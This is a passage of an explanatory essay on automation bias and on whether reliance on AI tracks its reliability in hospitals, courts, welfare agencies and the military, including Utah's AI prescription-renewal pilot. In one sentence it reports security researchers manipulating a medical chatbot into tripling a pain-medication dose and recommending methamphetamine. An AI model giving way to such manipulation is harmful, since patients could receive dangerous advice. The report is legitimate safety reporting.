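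*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The numbers are small, but experienced readers seem to have had firmer opinions of their own to weigh against the AI's.

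Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group got recommendations without errors, and the other got deliberate errors in three cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second averaged 73.3%; after adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

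If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Part of that loss comes from lacking correct advice, which the comparison group had on every case. The trial is small and first appeared as a preprint, but it shows that AI's mistakes still affected these doctors after they had taken a course on AI.

### Doctors who disregard right suggestions

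Other experiments found that doctors made too little use of good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) had professional radiologists estimate the chance of various diseases from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), seeing its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, which economists call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's estimates as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together.

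A 2024 trial with a language model had a similar result. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to the model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly helped doctors with patient care.

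The same habit can make a doctor rely too little on AI for one patient and too much for another. Suppose a radiologist always moves halfway from her own estimate to the AI's and treats a patient if the result is above 60%. The AI gives each of two patients a 90% chance of pneumonia. Her own estimate for the first is 20%, so she ends up at 55% and doesn't treat him, although he has pneumonia. Her estimate for the second is 40%, so she ends up at 65% and treats him, although he doesn't have it. Changing how much weight she always gives the AI could fix either mistake, but not both.

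The form of the advice may also matter. A doctor can easily copy a single suggested category, but she has to decide what to do with a probability. In the mammogram study, the system's first ten suggestions were also correct, which gave people reason to trust it before it made mistakes.

### What happens in working hospitals

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. They rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year.

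The agreement rates don't show whether this was learning or complacency. Suppose 15 of every 100 alarms are false. Radiologists who reject 30 must be rejecting at least 15 real clots. Those who reject 12 must be accepting at least 3 false alarms. The drop from 30 to 12 could therefore mean that radiologists made far fewer mistakes, or that they stopped looking closely and accepted nearly all the false alarms. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it is a limited measure of accuracy because most errors on a scan don't kill anyone.

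Individual radiologists using the same product in the same hospital system also differed. Some rejected half of the AI's alarms, and others accepted nearly all of them. Differences that large are hard to explain by how well the AI worked.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial in real clinics. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and the researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had its help from the notes of those who didn't. They call this compelling evidence that doctors hadn't just adopted the chatbot's assessments, which is too strong a conclusion. If the chatbot was usually right, a doctor who copied it would write much the same notes as one who worked out the answer herself. The researchers would have needed cases where the chatbot was wrong in order to tell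 copying from independent judgment.

### Patients

Patients can do badly even with a model that can give the right answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and how urgently they should get help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, such as a web search.

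| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right level of care no more often than the comparison group, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. Some left out symptoms that the model needed. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, so about half of the loss in accuracy came from conversations where they didn't. The other half came from people not picking the relevant condition out from the other suggestions.

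Those models are now old, and newer ones score much higher when researchers test them without patients. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations graded on criteria written by doctors. The company scored GPT-4o at 32% and its newer model o3 at 60%. But Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical tests nor simulated patients predicted how real people would do. Newer models may help by asking better questions and giving clearer answers, but a higher HealthBench score doesn't establish that patients make better decisions.

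Patients also have trouble telling good answers from bad. Shekar and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers, and GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, the others. Doctors had already sorted the AI's answers by accuracy, but the participants didn't know this.

| Answer | Average trust | Average satisfaction |
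|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 3.55 |

Participants trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and the accurate AI answers significantly more. Their trust may have depended a little on quality, but differences in style or completeness could also explain the higher ratings. Participants also said they would be quite likely to act on the inaccurate answers. They might not do so in practice, and people with a real illness might get a second opinion. But patients with no medical training can't be expected to notice an error that sounds plausible, so more accurate answers would probably protect them better than advice to be sceptical.

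### Hospitals that bought before the evidence

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells electronic medical records, offered hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had the model by 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

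Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alarm on about 181 stays, and only 22 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 44 sepsis cases. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without (0.5 is chance), while Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic disputed the study and said that hospitals needed to tune the model to their own patients. It later redesigned the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. The study also covered only one hospital system, Michigan's, so the model may have worked better elsewhere. That is a reason for each hospital to test the model before relying on it, but hospitals had clearly adopted it before independent evidence supported it. They already used Epic's records system, so the model was convenient to switch on, and no regulator had required a trial like the one for the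 IDx-DR eye test.

Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software, marks suspicious spots on mammograms. US radiologists took it up quickly after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for it. By 2008, they were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues (2015) then compared hundreds of thousands of mammograms read with and without it and found that it hadn't made radiologists more accurate, so the extra payment explains its spread better than its performance does.

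### A trial that supports adoption

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a newer AI system much more carefully. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to one where the AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones. The radiologists could see where the AI had marked suspicious areas.

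Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the number of readings by 44%. The rate of false alarms hardly changed. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers is a better test, because these include the cancers that screening missed. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening but before the next one is due.

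Those results came out in *The Lancet* in early 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI could have made the rate up to 18% higher, which is within the limit the researchers had set in advance of any increase below 20%. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

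A health service that adopts this arrangement now would be acting on good evidence of how it works in practice. The trial tested the radiologists and the AI together, so the health service wouldn't have to guess from the AI's score alone how doctors will use it. The trial doesn't support letting the AI clear mammograms that no radiologist has seen. It also doesn't show whether radiologists will lose skill over the years, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have done.

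### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

Utah plans to go further than Sweden in one respect, by letting an AI system act without a doctor approving each decision. In January 2026, the state announced that Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, would use AI to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft.

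A patient first proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks her prescription against Surescripts, a database of prescription records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If it finds no problems, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes her to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. It could originally renew 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

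The state agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against the company for these renewals. It also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. Patients can still sue. The agreement reduces the doctors' role in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy gets it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
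| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

This is a sensible order, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the safeguards meaningful. But the patient numbers are small. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, 250 patients without a serious error would rule out only error rates above 1.2%, and 1,250 would rule out rates above about 0.24%. The first phase has only slightly more patients than the list has drugs, so it may test many drugs once or not at all. The agreement also lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required scores.

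Later spot checks would find rare errors slowly. If the system made a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 renewals and handled 1,000 a month, doctors who checked 10% would find one about every ten months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase too. That conflicts with the agreement and would remove most of the protection the second phase is supposed to provide.

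### The evidence and the objections

Doctronic's main evidence was a study in which a team that included its founders compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI gave the same top diagnosis as the doctor in 81% of them and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these results convinced the founders that the system could safely renew prescriptions, and also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

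Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. An urgent care doctor has to work out what is causing a new complaint, while someone renewing a blood pressure drug has to check whether it still suits a patient whose kidney function may have changed since her last visit. Success at the first task is some evidence of success at the second, but the people who approved the pilot made the same kind of inference as a user who sees a chatbot summarise a court judgment and trusts it to find similar cases.

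In an April 2026 letter, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be stopped (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They also argued that each renewal needs a clinical judgment, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked for strong safeguards, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported suspending the pilot.

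The state refused. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a good answer about the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the third, in which no doctor would see most renewals.

Security researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to triple a dose of pain medication and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The renewal system has separate safeguards and can't prescribe controlled drugs, so this shows that someone can manipulate the company's AI but not that an ordinary patient would get a dangerous renewal.

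Missing information is probably the more serious risk. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office admits that Surescripts lacks blood tests, diagnoses and hospital notes, and that these matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It argues that ordinary care is often no better, since busy clinics approve renewals with little review, telehealth doctors often lack old records, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. For someone who would otherwise run out of medicine, an imperfect check may well be an improvement.

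The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records. It relied partly on the claim that the list of drugs already excluded those needing routine laboratory tests. But the same memo proposes requiring recent test results before renewing two blood thinners, an anti-clotting drug, and a diuretic on that list. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. The original list was evidently less cautious than the office assumed.

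The memo also found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not "be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the waiver and exempting renewals from the cap. A company that doesn't pay for its mistakes has less reason to look for them. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had reported at the launch that Doctronic carried malpractice insurance for the AI, but insurance is of little use to patients if the terms block their claims.

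### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious.

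Out of 100 requests, doctors immediately agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals. They questioned between six and seven, and the second doctor cleared all but about two of those. The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor looked only at renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the total.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they were checking a decision the AI had already made. Given the mammogram study's results, we should expect some of them to agree with recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves. A more informative test would have outside doctors decide a sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer. The state has started an independent review.

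About three months into the pilot, the office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. So far, a doctor has checked every decision the AI made, so the results can't show how safe it is without that check.

Utah nevertheless announced three more pilots in October 2026, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI will also renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will write initial prescriptions for acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the state kept the Doctronic pilot but dropped two drugs from the pilot's list. Nolla met with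 the licensing board before it was approved, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

Utah gave permission before there was good evidence about the task, although the phases were designed to collect that evidence before doctors stepped back. For authority to follow reliability, the state will have to hold the company in a phase, or stop the pilot, when the results are poor or too few. Nolla's doctors will approve prescriptions in advance for only its first 100 patients, too few to show that serious errors are rare. But Nolla's pilot covers eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so weaker evidence may be enough than for a blood thinner.

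## Does reliance on AI in courts, welfare offices and the armed forces follow how well it works?

How well a system works is only one influence on whether officials act on its output. American judges often overrule risk scores that predict misconduct better than they do. Welfare agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands demanded money from huge numbers of people who didn't owe it, partly because of crude or badly designed software. Officials also care who will be blamed for a mistake, and sometimes they have no choice because their agency has already decided for them.

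Courts also get less feedback than hospitals, because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for trial.

### Risk scores and bail

After an arrest, an American judge decides, often within minutes, whether to release the defendant until trial and whether to require money bail. A risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the twelve yes-or-no questions that made up the score Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013. An invented defendant might score as follows.

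| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Has not lived at a verified local address for the past year | 2 |
| Has no verified means of support | 1 |
| Faces a new charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Has a previous misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| Total | 12 |

Scores of 6 to 13 counted as moderate risk and scores of 14 or more as high risk. A history of drug abuse would add two points and make this defendant high risk. Judges saw the category but not the score.

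At first, Kentucky gave judges no advice on how to use the risk categories. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they waive money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants made up 90% of cases, but judges had waived money bail for only 32% of them just before the law. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that judges then waived it about 50% more often in these cases. Some judges may have ignored the categories until the law told them to look. Allowing for this, Albright attributes a rise of 30–40% to the recommendation itself, among defendants near the cut-off for high risk.

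The score was no more accurate than before, so better predictions can't explain that rise. Albright's explanation is that when the legislature recommends release, it shares the blame if release goes wrong. Without that recommendation, a judge risks more blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for jailing someone harmless, because only the first mistake is visible. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since some judges may just have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes.

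Judges still ignored much of the advice. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the advice, but it rose by 4. Both studies can be right, because some people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges also ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

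### Are judges right to overrule the score?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Since the algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases, the judges were harsher than it recommended for roughly ten of every 100 defendants and more lenient for roughly nine.

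To compare the judges with the algorithm, the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this for defendants detained by stricter judges using the records of judges who released almost everyone. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been rearrested.

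On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, although they overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and for similar-looking defendants. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

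It would be hard to fix the problem by letting only the best judges overrule the algorithm, because Angelova and colleagues' estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show which judges those were.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an algorithm that uses a defendant's age and criminal history and that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases, in a random half of which the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, but seeing it made no detectable difference to how often the judge was right. Always following the PSA would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it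 would have meant cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble.

The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm could rank defendants by risk. The Wisconsin study tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank people well and still do harm if someone sets its cut-off in the wrong place.

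*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges were harsher than the PSA. In 52.7% of all cases, judges who didn't see its advice demanded cash bail where the PSA would have recommended release without it. Among judges who saw the advice, the figure was 46.1%. As a share of the cases where the PSA favored release without cash bail, this was a drop from about 80% to 72%. The advice had some effect, but judges still rejected most of the recommendations to release.

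Imai and colleagues also explain why a judge might reasonably disagree with an accurate score. The score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but the judge also needs to know what difference bail would make. Two defendants who each have a 30% chance of reoffending without bail get the same score, even if bail would cut the first one's chance to 10% and leave the second one's unchanged. In the Utah data, whether showing judges the score did any good depended on how bad the researchers considered cash bail to be compared with a new crime.

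### Judges with other aims

Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced sentences. Offenders who just qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative got one. The incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders didn't change overall, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, judges seemed to use the scores less.

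Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the algorithm gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed the algorithm fully, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for the young. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may therefore agree with the prediction and still think prison is wrong for him. Counting that decision as underreliance would assume that the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime.

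### Citations to cases that don't exist

Judges often reject scores that took them no effort to get. Lawyers and litigants have made the opposite mistake with language models, submitting text they could have checked but didn't. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The latest exact count, from the company blog Vaquill, is 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

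The total has tripled in less than ten months, but it doesn't measure how often AI misleads lawyers. According to its own description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database tracks legal decisions, not every fake citation or every use of AI in court, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without such an error. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, so the number of bad filings could rise even if each user became more careful. Judges have presumably also got better at spotting them.

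Looking up a citation takes a couple of minutes, and a lawyer who files a fake one can face a fine or suspension, so by the earlier arithmetic on checking, the lookup is almost always worth doing. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases and 26% were misleading descriptions of real ones. Confirming that a case exists won't catch a misleading description of it, so someone also has to read the case.

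Specialist software reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering.

Judges' own offices have made the same mistake. In 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a ruling that contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that named people who had nothing to do with the case. Both later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that a junior staff member had used AI (ChatGPT in one office, Perplexity in the other) and that the draft had gone out without the office's usual checks for such errors.

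### Three welfare scandals

A judge can ignore a risk score, but many welfare claimants faced software whose output took effect unless they could disprove it.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a fraud-detection system, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with their employers', and one of its methods spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. If the figures didn't match, the system sent the claimant questions, often through an online account they no longer used. It could treat a failure to reply as an admission of fraud. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

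Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar error with annual income. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. Robodebt would treat her as having earned $500 in every fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she would seem to owe $250 for each of 13 fortnights, or $3,250, even though she owes nothing.

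The Dutch tax authority used a more sophisticated system, a self-learning model that from 2013 scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain mistakes. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported that they weren't told why an application had scored highly. They then interpreted the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could oblige parents to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

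| System | What later reviews found | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 93% of 22,427 fully automated fraud findings were wrong | Agency managers, or staff with time to review cases |
| Robodebt | Averaged income alone couldn't lawfully prove a debt; the scheme wrongly claimed about A$1.8 billion from more than 400,000 people | Ministers, senior officials and government lawyers |
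| Dutch childcare benefit | The state has recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims | Ministers, tax officials and the highest administrative court |

Of these findings, only Michigan's is an error rate for automated decisions. Some people in the Robodebt scheme did owe money, though the government had no lawful proof of it. The Dutch total includes parents whom officials had singled out without the model, so it doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

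Mistaken faith in computers explains little of this. In Michigan, the system could issue a finding of fraud without an official looking at the case, so nobody had to believe the finding. The state had also cut about a third of the agency's staff around the time the system launched.

In Australia, some officials knew the method was wrong. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the cases, warned her superiors that the scheme was charging people money they didn't owe. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The government didn't lodge an appeal, which would have risked a binding decision, and kept collecting from everyone else. It had promised in its budget that the scheme would save more than a billion dollars.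 A royal commission later found that officials had misled the cabinet about the legal problem.

In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. Parliament had demanded toughness after an earlier fraud scandal, and the government expected the extra checks to pay for themselves. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

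Belief in the software may still have had a small effect. A Dutch official who saw only that a file was high-risk had reason to suspect the parents before opening it. Ministers may also have found it easier to defend a computerised scheme than a plan to send thousands of people unproven bills. But more sceptical staff wouldn't have been enough to stop Robodebt, since sceptics had already objected without success. As in the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions, the accused had to find evidence against a system whose records they often couldn't see.

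### Patriot missiles

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both of its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

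The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly also seems to have failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software.

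In the Hornet case, the crew may not have meant to fire. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

Trusting the software would have made more sense under the heavy missile attack that the army had prepared for. Over Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the system, counted two friendly aircraft among the 11 targets that Patriots engaged.

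Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that a little knowledge of AI may worsen automation bias, which complicates the case for teaching operators more about automation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them reconsider after advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

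If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could move them from excessive doubt to excessive trust. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their decisions. The researchers also measured participants' knowledge of AI rather than assigning it at random, and people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

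In early 2026, the US defence department and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fell out over who should decide how the military could use AI. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI wasn't reliable enough to run them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the AI more reliable, but that the department hadn't accepted.

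The department said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a private company dictating how the military could lawfully operate. When Anthropic refused to change its position, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

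Neither side publicly claimed that Claude was ready to choose targets by itself, but they disagreed about who should make that judgment. Anthropic knows its model's failures better than any customer does, and a supplier can normally refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The department knows more about combat, answers to elected politicians and has long experience of testing weapons. It could also reasonably worry that a supplier might withdraw a tool that troops depended on.

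Testing whether such a weapon was reliable enough would be difficult. Showing that it attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements would take thousands of trials, and those trials would have to resemble a future war against an enemy who is trying to fool the system.

### Laws that put a person in charge

Many governments have responded to such risks by requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act says that people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. High-risk systems include those that help judges apply the law and those that help authorities decide who gets welfare benefits. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

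These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a later law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the court and welfare systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. California took up the same idea for employment in 2026, with a limit on firing workers by AI alone.

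Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people can't provide the oversight most of them assume. Overseers tend to accept bad advice, reject good advice and treat some groups worse than others when they use their discretion. An experiment he ran with Yiling Chen supports part of this. According to *Man and machine* (2026), people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

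Green's second objection is that oversight rules can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency can adopt a dubious algorithm because an official will check it, then blame the official when it fails. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

The bail studies provide one counterargument to Green. Some judges did improve on the algorithm, and in Dane County the judge did better than the PSA would have done alone. People can therefore improve decisions, at least when they have information that the algorithm lacks. This supports human oversight where an agency can measure its reviewers' results, though few agencies measure them.

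Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several others, including treating people with dignity and having someone who can be held responsible. A worker who loses her job may want to argue with a human even if the software is usually right. The three scholars agree with Green that lawmakers too often add a human without saying what the job is. If the purpose is to hear the worker out, the law should give the manager time to listen and the power to change the decision, and the rule should not be judged by accuracy.

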